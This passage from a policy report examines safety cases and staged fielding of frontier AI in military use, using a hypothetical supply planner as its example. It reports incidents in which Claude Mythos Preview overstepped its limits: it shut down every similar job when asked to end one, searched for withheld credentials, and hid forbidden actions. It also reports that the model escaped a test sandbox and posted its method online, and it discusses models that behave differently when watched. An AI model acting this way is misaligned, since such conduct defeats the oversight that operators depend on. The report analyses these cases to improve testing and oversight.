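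Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

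This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have redacted their text or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions and they kept all their conclusions. A buyer should still take their reasoning seriously, because it implies that the favourable verdict does not carry over to a more capable successor if limited ability is the main reason the model is safe.

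Safeguards and monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The August report disclosed a gap in a classifier, an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse, that had gone undetected for eleven months. A safety case that cited the filter during that time would have been wrong about it. Similarly, when Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, it found three incidents and missed a fourth. Staff came across the missing group of transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The wider search is much better evidence, but in July the first search would have looked complete.

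The evidence for trust was also incomplete. AISI disclosed Mythos 5's July attack ten days before the August report came out, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. A safety case for the planner should list an event like that as an open defeater to sub-claim D, and the commander should not sign until it is resolved.

METR had much greater access when it later reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which had been revised since the company's previous report. Such a threshold is meant to give warning before the inability argument fails. If experts with good access cannot tell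 whether a model has crossed it, a headquarters should assume that the warning may come late.

### The Nimrod safety case

Anthropic at least published its doubts and let outsiders criticise its argument. The loss of a British aircraft shows what can happen when people start writing a safety case already sure of the answer. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe, which the aircraft's design placed close to parts of the fuel system. This danger had existed for decades.

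BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find dangers of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The safety case treated a fuel leak as improbable in the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, although the fleet had a long history of leaks. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

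Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People who believed this had no reason to look hard for a fatal flaw. They treated the safety case as a document they had to complete, and everyone could point to somebody else who was checking it. The finished case may have been worse than none, because it suggested that someone had already looked for the danger.

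A headquarters could easily repeat the mistake. If the old planner has worked for two years, staff may write the case for the new one by changing the version number and copying the hazard list. Every box would be filled, but the entry for C would cite 50 break-in exercises that a different model had failed. A reviewer can check for this by asking the staff who wrote the case which result would have made them reject the planner. If they cannot name one, or if they chose it after seeing the results, the case assumes its conclusion.

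Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and produced largely by the people who operate the equipment. Short cases would help with AI too, since Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and few commanders will read that much. But a short case can leave out unfavourable evidence, so the full test records should be available to anyone who has to approve the case.

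### Old thresholds and general-purpose models

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, argue more basically that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and loosened its meaning. Traditionally, society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then write a safety case to show that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West trace this division of labour to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr suggested an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought technical experts in a democracy should measure the risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it.

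Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have merged the two roles. They criticise a Google DeepMind framework for using a safety case to set a target, when the case should show that a system meets a target set elsewhere. They also object to claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because the companies neither quantify the claim nor define a catastrophe. An official who reads "safety case" or "red-teaming" in a supplier's documents may wrongly assume that the work meets military standards. They believe that talk of an arms race with China makes officials more willing to accept this.

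The established standards are more exact. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which grade a protective function by how often it fails when needed. At level 1, the lowest, it fails between 1% and 10% of the time, and at level 4 between 0.001% and 0.01%. The duty officers who caught nine in ten of the old summariser's errors missed 10%, which would only just qualify for level 1. Anyone who calls human review a strong safeguard should address this comparison.

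A common reply is that these thresholds suit narrow systems whose designers can state in advance what the system is for, such as a valve with one job and a few ways to fail. A developer releasing a frontier model could not list its thousands of possible uses, let alone assign a tolerable failure rate to each, and Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse of such models immature. Older military practice does not always require a number either, since MIL-STD-882E avoids estimating how likely software is to fail. Testing may also be unable to verify a very strict threshold.

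The reply is convincing for developers but much less so for the organisations that use their models. The headquarters knows its planner's purpose, its users and the consequences of a wrong order, so it can set a limit and test against it. Khlaaf and West make a similar point using aviation, where regulators certify a particular type of aircraft against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. The model's generality is a good reason to add claims about what else the system could do, as C and D do for the planner, but not to drop the error limit from the top claim. Ziosi and colleagues, who do not side wholly with the developers either, warn that new safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management.

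Khlaaf and West are less persuasive when they dismiss concern about models' dangerous abilities and intentions as speculative. They wrote in 2025, before the July incident and the Zero Energy test. A traditional hazard analysis that treated the planner as ordinary software would probably have omitted sub-claim D. Still, this evidence does not weaken their argument about who should set the threshold. The supplier can report how often the planner fails, but the commander, or someone more senior, should decide what failure rate is acceptable before seeing the supplier's figures.

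Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that developers are ready for formal safety cases. She thinks companies' public claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside researchers should focus first on producing evidence. That seems right for claims about all of a company's models, but the staff can already write claims about a single planner on a single network that are precise enough to be proved wrong, and they would learn by trying which evidence they lack.

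### What defence bodies require

No defence body appears to require a safety case specifically for frontier models. Britain comes closest, because its Defence Standard 00-56 calls for safety cases for military systems. A contract that applies the standard to a system containing a frontier model would therefore require one. But the standard is mainly about physical harm to people, so a contractor might argue that it does not apply to software that only proposes fuel orders.

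American practice relies more on separate hazard analyses, test reports and signatures. None of MIL-STD-882E, Directive 3000.09, Section 1533 or Section 1535 requires a single argument that connects all the evidence to a claim about one use. The Pentagon could add this requirement to the assessment framework due in June 2027, at least for high-tier uses. It would also need to require authors to mark every sub-claim that depends on the model's limited ability, so that replacing the model automatically reopens those parts of the case.

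## Fielding in stages

A safety case leaves some doubts that only real use can settle. The supply planner's case recorded that its trial had included few wartime requests and that the officers may have been unusually alert. Staged fielding lets an organisation investigate such doubts while little depends on the system. The organisation gives the system more users, tasks or permissions step by step, and decides at each step whether to continue, stop or withdraw.

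### Five steps and the way back

The usual sequence starts in an isolated sandbox, where the system cannot affect real operations. Next comes parallel running, in which staff operate the new system beside the existing one and compare their outputs before anyone relies on the new one. A few people then use it for real work, then many people, and only after that does it get more authority. For the supply planner, the steps might look like this:

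| Step | Entry condition | What staff measure | When they stop | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sandbox | Testers have tried to break out and failed | Errors on past requests, attempts to exceed permissions | Any contact with an outside system | Delete the copy |
| Parallel running | Sandbox errors are within the commander's limit | Orders on which the old and new planners differ, and which was right | The new planner makes more serious errors than the old one | Switch it off, as the old planner is still in charge |
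| Limited users | Officers have caught enough of the new planner's own errors | Serious errors that get past the officers, time spent checking | A second serious error takes effect | Ten officers return to the old planner |
| Wider use | Staff can explain every serious error so far | Error rates for each unit and condition | The same fault appears in two units | Units return one by one, if the old planner can still serve them all |
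| More authority | A senior official approves it separately | Sent orders that an officer would have stopped | Any order above the permitted quantity | Remove the permission and recall the convoys |

Parallel running takes little staff time because officers can concentrate on disagreements. If the two planners agree on 950 of 1,000 orders, officers have only 50 to examine closely. They should also check a random sample of the other 950, since both planners may have made the same mistake.

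The limited-user step can easily give too favourable a result, because volunteers tend to be keen and good with computers and may spot errors that a tired officer elsewhere would miss. Choosing some of the ten officers at random would reduce this bias.

Going back to the old planner also gets harder with time. After a year, officers may have forgotten how to use it, and its supplier may have switched it off. A headquarters that uses the old planner one day a month would at least find out when it no longer can. Someone other than the programme's manager should decide whether to stop, because the manager will usually be able to find a reason to discount the latest failure.

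### What the stages can catch

Suppose the new planner strands a unit without fuel once in every 2,000 orders, but nobody knows this rate yet. This failure is much more serious than the errors the commander agreed to tolerate. The army fields the planner in four stages. The chance of at least one failure in n orders is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^n, and the expected number of failures is n/2,000.

| Stage | Orders | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
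|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 99% | 5 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 500 |

The planner has about a 1 in 260 chance of getting through the first three stages without a failure. If the army stops after the third stage, it suffers five or six failures on average instead of about 506, avoiding 99% of the harm. The first stage adds very little to this protection, because even a planner this bad has a 95% chance of passing it.

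Withdrawing the planner after a single failure would be too strict, because even a much better planner, which fails once in 100,000 orders, would have about a 10% chance of failing in the third stage. If the army instead investigates the first failure in that stage and withdraws the planner after the second, it will reject the bad planner 96% of the time and the good one only 0.5% of the time.

The last step in this example is also too big. By the 3/n rule, a third stage with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 failures in a million orders. An extra stage of 100,000 orders, also with no failures, would reduce that figure to 30.

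### When a clean record misleads

All of this assumes that people notice failures, that they can fix them, and that failures don't become more frequent or serious as more people use the planner. If officers notice only one stranded unit in ten, perhaps because units borrow fuel from their neighbours, there is a 61% chance that they will notice none in the third stage.

The early stages may not include wartime conditions. Suppose the planner fails only when jamming delays units' position reports, and then on one order in 20. If jamming affects one peacetime order in 10,000, the first three stages have about a 5% chance of showing a failure. In a war where jamming affects one order in ten, a million orders would include 5,000 failures, ten times as many as in the original example. Running more peacetime orders would be a very slow way to find this fault, whereas an exercise with 100 orders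 affected by jamming would have a 99% chance of revealing it.

An enemy who finds a weakness during the second stage has good reason not to exploit it until the whole army depends on the planner. The early stages would then reveal no enemy attack, however long they lasted. The army can run its own attacks on the planner during those stages, but it also needs to limit the damage a successful enemy attack could do, for instance by keeping the second signature on large orders.

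Sometimes a single failure does all the harm. If the one order in 2,000 sends a whole theatre's fuel reserve to the wrong port, the third stage has a 99% chance of causing the kind of disaster that fielding in stages is meant to prevent. Early stages therefore need a cap on what one order can move. Even with a cap, small failures can combine as use grows. If one headquarters acts on a false report about a bridge, a few lorries are delayed, but if 30 planners act on it at once, they may send every convoy down the same road.

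Finally, the planner may behave differently when little is at stake. This could be deliberate, if it recognises that people are watching it closely, or it could be because a planner that can only propose orders rarely meets a restriction that stops it from finishing a task. If it oversteps only once it can send orders itself, reviewing its proposals will not reveal the problem, however many the army checks. The army should therefore treat a planner with more authority as a new system and go back to the first 100 orders. It should do the same if the supplier changes the model partway through.

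### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is an example of what an early stage can miss. Anthropic's staff could start using earlier models as soon as the models had passed the tests run during training. According to its system card, Mythos Preview was first kept for 24 hours from the internal tools that let a model act on the company's systems. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of test, including a replay of a week of real staff requests. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and internal use began on 24 February.

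The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when Anthropic monitored that internal use. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it shut down every similar job anyone was running. Other versions searched for login details that the company had deliberately withheld. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, the model did something it seemed to know was forbidden and then tried to hide it. At that rate, even 10,000 test runs would have had less than a 10% chance of including one such case.

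Part of Anthropic's explanation was that its automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions. It also described a conflict between limiting access to a few testers and covering the variety of work the whole staff would give the model. Any limited-user stage has this problem, because restricting access for safety also excludes unusual situations.

In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model for defensive cybersecurity only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. The company's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. This stage also showed that people could not repair the flaws as fast as the model found them, a problem that no test of the model alone would have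 revealed. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had been fixed, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about the low number of repairs and Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but withholding them left outsiders unable to check the results of the stage.

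Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced access for about 150 more organisations once they met the company's security requirements. It also said that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public because it now considered its safeguards strong enough. Separate AI filters send risky requests to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company went from considering no safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in less than three months.

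The 150 new organisations can hardly have influenced a decision made a week later. The first 50 had mostly shown how useful the model was to defenders, but the public release depended on how well the filters would resist strangers trying to misuse the model. Evidence on that came from separate tests, in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none, though AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic had not announced a measurable standard for the safeguards, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards met the entry condition.

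Users needed a fallback almost immediately. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the new models after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic improved its filters, government researchers tested them, and general access returned on 1 July. A headquarters that had replaced its old planner with this model would have had to plan by hand for nearly three weeks, with no warning.

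### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 with plans to offer it to more than three million service members, civilians and contractors, as Vincent reports, rather than starting with a small group. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, reports the department's chief technology officer as saying that 80,000 staff were using commercial AI tools in December and 1.5 million by June 2026.

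*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes another official who gives the same figure of 80,000 for the start of the administration, almost a year before the portal existed, when staff had mainly used models built in-house. The 80,000 were therefore not a trial group for the portal. In September that official put the number of people who had used GenAI.mil at 1.7 million, about half a million of them nearly every day. The headline of *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week, so even the number of users is uncertain.

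None of these figures measures errors, and they show little about quality because the Pentagon mandated the portal's use (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Officials say that AI can cut the time to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, but Rogelberg notes that it is still unclear whether the work is any good.

This scale leaves very little time to react. If 1.5 million people each made ten requests a week, the portal would handle three million requests every working day. The last stage of the worked example, which covers a million uses, would take less than half a day, and a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce 1,500 failures a day.

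The portal's entry conditions mostly concern security. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT in August "after months of security testing". Both ChatGPT and Grok have clearance for sensitive unclassified data, and officials plan to put frontier models on secret and top-secret networks later. Starting with less sensitive data is a sensible way to stage adoption because a leak does less damage, but it does not show how often the models mislead their users.

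Opening the portal to everyone at once is defensible for office work, where a person reads each draft and can correct it. It is harder to defend for agents, which can carry out several steps on their own. Harper reports that staff had already created 100,000 agents earlier in the year, so some users may have moved to the last step in the table, more authority, without anyone deciding that they should.

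### Hurricane forecasts and feedback in war

The US National Hurricane Center has adopted AI models more gradually. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how the centre and its partners tested the models before any operational use. Forecasters then tried them out during the 2025 season and began to use them as guidance alongside their older tools. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that in 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult. The specialists still write the official forecast.

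The centre can do this well because it soon learns who was right. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe the scoring. Every six hours, forecasters predict a storm's position and strength at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, analysts compare each prediction with what the storm did. They also compare it with a simple baseline, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms:

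skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline misses by 200 miles and the forecast by 60, the skill is 70%. The baseline tends to do better in an easy season, so forecasters get less credit for easy storms. The headquarters could likewise compare its planner with a simple rule such as "send each unit what it used last week". If the planner cannot beat this rule in a quiet month, its results for that month are weak evidence of skill.

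In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that it was ahead again in September 2026. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the European forecasting centre's conventional model ranked near the middle for 2025 tracks up to 72 hours ahead but did well at four and five days, a difference that a single overall score could have hidden.

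Even the centre's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they covered only 13 tropical storms and successive forecasts for one storm are often wrong in the same way. Hogsett warns against judging a model by a single success or failure. Meszaros (2026) reports one such success in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. For Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana.

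Armies get far less feedback than hurricane forecasters do. Hurricanes come every year, while an army may go a decade without a major war. Forecasts also don't affect a hurricane's path, so the centre can score every model against the same storm, but a supply order changes what happens next. If the staff follow the new planner, they never see where the old planner's order would have led, so running both planners in parallel during a war shows that they disagree but often not which was right. When a unit runs out of fuel, the planner may have been wrong, or the enemy may have destroyed a lorry that nobody has yet reported missing. The enemy also changes its methods once it sees where the convoys go.

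The staff can still check some of the planner's work quickly, such as its predictions of how much fuel each unit will burn, which they can score within days, even on exercise. But good fuel predictions are not evidence that it can choose a safe road under attack. The hurricane centre experimented for a whole season, whereas the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models would leave time for only a few weeks of fuel figures.

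### Leaving the sandbox

Congress has legislated for the first of the five steps. Section 1534 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a task force on AI sandboxes by 1 April 2026 (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")*, 2025). The task force had to brief Congress on its goals by 1 August and will end on 1 January 2030. The law defines a sandbox as a "secure, isolated computing environment" where people of any technical ability can try out AI "without affecting operational systems".

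The task force must work out what users across the department need, list the sandboxes that already exist, save money through shared contracts, speed up security approvals for the sandboxes' components and write guidance for users. Its listed duties do not include setting a rule for when a tool may leave a sandbox. Basumallik and colleagues say the task force will need a way to judge when experiments are ready to "graduate from sandboxes", and they want successful ones to do so efficiently. Without a rule, the department could keep a good tool in a sandbox for years or release a bad one because a demonstration impressed a senior officer.

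The isolation also needs checking whenever a stronger model is introduced, because a sandbox that is safe for beginners using an ordinary model may not contain a much more capable one. During testing, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured sandbox. The model gained broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few services, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

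An exit rule for the supply planner could fit on one page. It would specify the version and the task, set a maximum number of serious errors in a fixed number of requests, and require a minimum share of those requests to involve jamming or false reports. It would also name the official who decides and set a deadline for the decision, so that the planner isn't forgotten. A planner that passed could move only to parallel running, in which both planners run but only the old one's plans are used.

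## Weighing delay against early fielding

Someone has to set a deadline for moving the planner out of the sandbox. Another month of testing may reveal a serious fault, but it also leaves officers with the weaker tool for that month. The Pentagon's leaders have been fairly open about which they think is worse, missing a fault or delaying a better tool.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells senior leaders that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not define imperfect alignment. The term could mean anything from a model that ignores a formatting request to one that seizes another unit's fuel.

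Hegseth argues that frontier models improve so quickly that a force using models "months or years old" gives up much of its advantage. He therefore ordered the chief AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. A supplier's ability to meet this schedule becomes a primary criterion in future purchases, but no unit is required to field a model by day 30.

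He also told officials to remove "blockers", in which he includes security authorisations, testing and certification, and to judge risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement. On its face, this power covers the Pentagon's own testing manuals and perhaps parts of Directive 3000.09, but not the assessment framework that Congress ordered in Section 1533. The Senate committee's draft defence act would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, so the board could not waive it. The committee does not oppose speed, since the Arms Control Association reports that it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

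The strategy's reporting rules may affect behaviour more than the board does. Leaders of seven priority projects must report every month on how fast they deploy, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Suppose one manager spends two months finding a dangerous fault and another fields the same system immediately. The first will look worse in the monthly reports until the fault appears in the second's system. The chief AI office could correct this by counting serious errors as part of mission impact.

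The best evidence for Hegseth's complaint is how long approval paperwork can take. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon's AI chief said that an authorisation to operate can take up to two years, so a model may be out of date before anyone uses it. That wait is very hard to defend, especially for an approval that mainly concerns network security.

The department has not clearly met its 30-day target. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro became available on the portal in April after several weeks in preview, so the result depends on whether a preview counts as deployment. ChatGPT took longer. Tucker reports that work on a version for sensitive unclassified data began in February, and that in June an OpenAI official expected it in early July. It arrived on 31 August without OpenAI's latest frontier model, which DefenseScoop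 reported staff would get "soon". A first connection to a secure network probably takes longer than later updates, so these dates may understate how fast the department can now move.

The department is also willing to go without a leading model for reasons other than safety. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was absent from the August additions because of a dispute in which Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance. Hegseth's strategy calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use". The department evidently does not think having every top model immediately outweighs all other concerns.

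### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, orders national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay". It also requires them to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that maintains its performance under other conditions. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct the system.

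For the supply planner, steerability might mean that engineers can make it prefer a safe road to a short one, and controllability might mean that officers can see a convoy going the wrong way and recall it. But the memorandum sets no minimum for any of the four qualities. It requires testing but does not state that an agency must finish the tests before fielding, and an official could read "controllability" as permission to field first and correct later. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes well the underlying assumption that speed and safety can proceed in parallel.

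The order of events supports this reading. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions agreements in May with eight AI companies to deploy their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. The standard testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered were not due until October.

The 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September and the 120-day ones on 3 October. Outsiders can see little of what they produced:

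| Task | Due | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | Still pending on 24 July, according to Tan; no public text appears to have followed |
| Write a policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | No public text apparent |
| Issue a classified annex | 3 September | Secret, so outsiders cannot tell |
| Plan computing facilities and an AI test range | 3 September | No public plan apparent |
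| Speed up purchases of models from several suppliers | 3 October | More models on GenAI.mil, though work on ChatGPT began before the memorandum |
| Submit a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance | 3 October | No public text apparent; White House officials review it first |
| Submit standard testing methods | 3 October | No public text apparent; they may stay classified |

Officials may still have met the deadlines, since the last two tasks required them only to submit a draft for review, and a classified testing method may be sound. But a programme manager without access to those documents has speed targets and no published minimum standard to weigh against them.

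One public document did appear at about the right time. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. The guidance covers how staff build software with AI's help, and no public source links it to NSPM-11.

### The case against haste

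In a letter about the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that an accident with a hastily fielded system could lead an ally to restrict American bases or flights over its territory. An adversary who knew this would have a reason to cause such an accident. The harm from one flaw could then far exceed the immediate damage, and the probability of failure would depend partly on how much an enemy stood to gain. This argument applies well beyond weapons.

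The letter's complaint about the 90-day deadline is about the policy, not any one system, but a hurried policy affects every system approved under it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects on civil-liberties grounds, calling the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights and privacy "lip service". Small Wars Journal views the memorandum more favourably but agrees that it creates no dedicated mechanism to enforce those promises.

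Fielding and testing a system in parallel requires enough testers, because faster fielding with fewer of them leaves users to find more of the faults. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a GAO audit that found the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The department has also cut its independent weapons-testing office, and Senator Warren's office complained in *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* (2025) that officials would not explain why.

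Panter, in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, thinks that both enthusiasts and critics exaggerate. A force that expects too much of AI may become overconfident and add new weaknesses, while one that expects too little may give an opponent a decisive advantage. Panter's example of excessive alarm is a group of studies in which off-the-shelf language models escalated simulated crises, often to nuclear war. In a counter-study, simple instructions such as "be cautious" greatly reduced the escalation. That result is a fair criticism of tests that use a model in a way no competent staff would. It is weaker evidence that instructions make a model safe, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in AISI's replay even after the researchers told it not to. Panter advises hiring independent evaluators and fielding systems in phases, which is slower than Hegseth's strategy but would still let fielding continue.

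### Amodei's proposed wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described political institutions as very slow to act.

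Amodei's wait is compatible with the Pentagon's 30-day rule. The wait limits how quickly AI can speed up its own development, while Hegseth's rule concerns how quickly a customer gets a finished model. If a developer released a model on the day it finished training, the headquarters could be using the planner on day 30, but the developer would have to wait until day 60 or later to use the same model in its own research.

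The two cases also differ in who bears the consequences. If the headquarters fields a bad planner, its own units run short of fuel, and the commander can withdraw the planner. But a model that helps build a dangerous successor could harm people who had no part in the decision, and a developer that waits alone may fall behind one that doesn't. This is why Amodei asks for legislation. A military buyer would still get some benefit from the wait, because outside evaluators would have longer to study the model, but the commander can't use the length of that wait to decide how long to test a supply planner.

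### A worked comparison

Hegseth's comparison of two risks has no numbers in it. Adding some shows what a person has to believe to agree with him.

Suppose the new planner would be useful for 12 months before something better replaces it. Each month in use, it would save fuel and staff time worth one unit. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, which would do C units of damage in total if the planner entered service. A three-month test would have a 70% chance of catching the flaw, and the headquarters would then reject the planner.

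If the commander fields it now, the expected result is the full benefit minus the expected damage:

12 − 0.10 × C

If the staff test first, only nine useful months remain. The test rejects the planner 7% of the time (70% of 10%), in which case the headquarters gets neither benefit nor damage. A flaw slips through 3% of the time. The expected result is:

0.93 × 9 − 0.03 × C = 8.37 − 0.03 × C

If the flaw costs 50 units, or about four years of savings, fielding now yields 7.0 and testing first yields 6.9, which is nearly the same. If it costs 100 units, fielding now yields 2.0 and testing first yields 5.4, so testing is clearly better. The two choices are equal when the flaw costs about 52 units.

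The example is generous to both sides in places. It assumes that the test never rejects a sound planner, which favours testing. It also assumes that a flawed planner does no more damage in 12 months than in nine, which favours fielding now. Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Flaw cost above which testing first is better |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
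| The chance of a flaw is 2% | 223 |
| The chance of a flaw is 20% | 30 |
| The test catches 30% of flaws | 109 |
| The test catches 90% of flaws | 42 |
| The test takes one month | 25 |
| The test takes six months | 92 |
| The test also rejects one sound planner in ten | 63 |

The staff can estimate the monthly savings from a short trial, and they know how long the test will take. But for a system more capable than any before it, they have only a poor idea of how likely a flaw is, how much loss it would cause and how likely the test is to catch it. One sensible officer could put the chance of a flaw at 2% and another at 20%. If the flaw would cause a loss of 100 units, testing first is the better choice when the chance of a flaw is above about 4.7%, so the first officer should field the planner now and the second should test it. No trial the headquarters can run in a few weeks is likely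 to settle which of them is right.

A weak test raises the break-even point. If the planner recognises most tests, so that they catch only 30% of flaws, waiting three months for the result is less worthwhile, but fielding the planner is no safer. With a flaw cost of 200 units, fielding now yields −8 and testing first with the weak test yields about −5.3, so the commander should do neither and keep the old planner, an option that debates about delay tend to leave out.

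Having an old planner also makes speed less valuable. The calculation counts a whole unit a month as the new planner's benefit, as if the headquarters would otherwise have nothing. If the old planner already saves 0.8 units a month, delay loses only the difference of 0.2, and testing becomes the better choice once a flaw would do more than about 10 units of harm. Hegseth is right that a force with months-old models loses something, but it loses only a few months of improvement. His argument is strongest where a new model makes a new task possible, which is also where the staff know least about how the model might fail.

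War strengthens the case for early fielding only if it raises the planner's benefit by a larger factor than the cost of a flaw. If fighting makes the monthly benefit five times as large, the break-even cost rises from 52 to about 259. But a unit that runs out of fuel under fire suffers far more than one on exercise. If war also multiplies the cost of a flaw by five, the better choice is the same as in peacetime. An official who judges risk "as if we were at war" therefore has to raise both the benefit and the cost of a flaw.

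Staged fielding can do better than either full fielding now or waiting for the test. Suppose a few officers use the planner under tight limits during the three-month test, producing half a unit of benefit a month, and the limits keep the damage from any flaw in that period to five units. The expected result is then 7.9 if a flaw would do 50 units of damage in full service and 6.4 if it would do 100, better than both original choices in each case. This is the best argument for pursuing speed and safety together, but it depends entirely on the limits holding, and a planner able to get past its permissions could remove them.

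### How nuclear regulators limit the trade

American nuclear regulators face a similar choice when a power company asks to relax a rule at an existing plant, for example by inspecting a pump less often. The company saves money and the risk goes up slightly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which dates from 1998 and which the agency last revised in 2018, explains how to judge such requests. It sets out five principles that a change should satisfy, and each has a rough counterpart for the planner:

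| Principle for a reactor | Counterpart for the planner |
|---|---|
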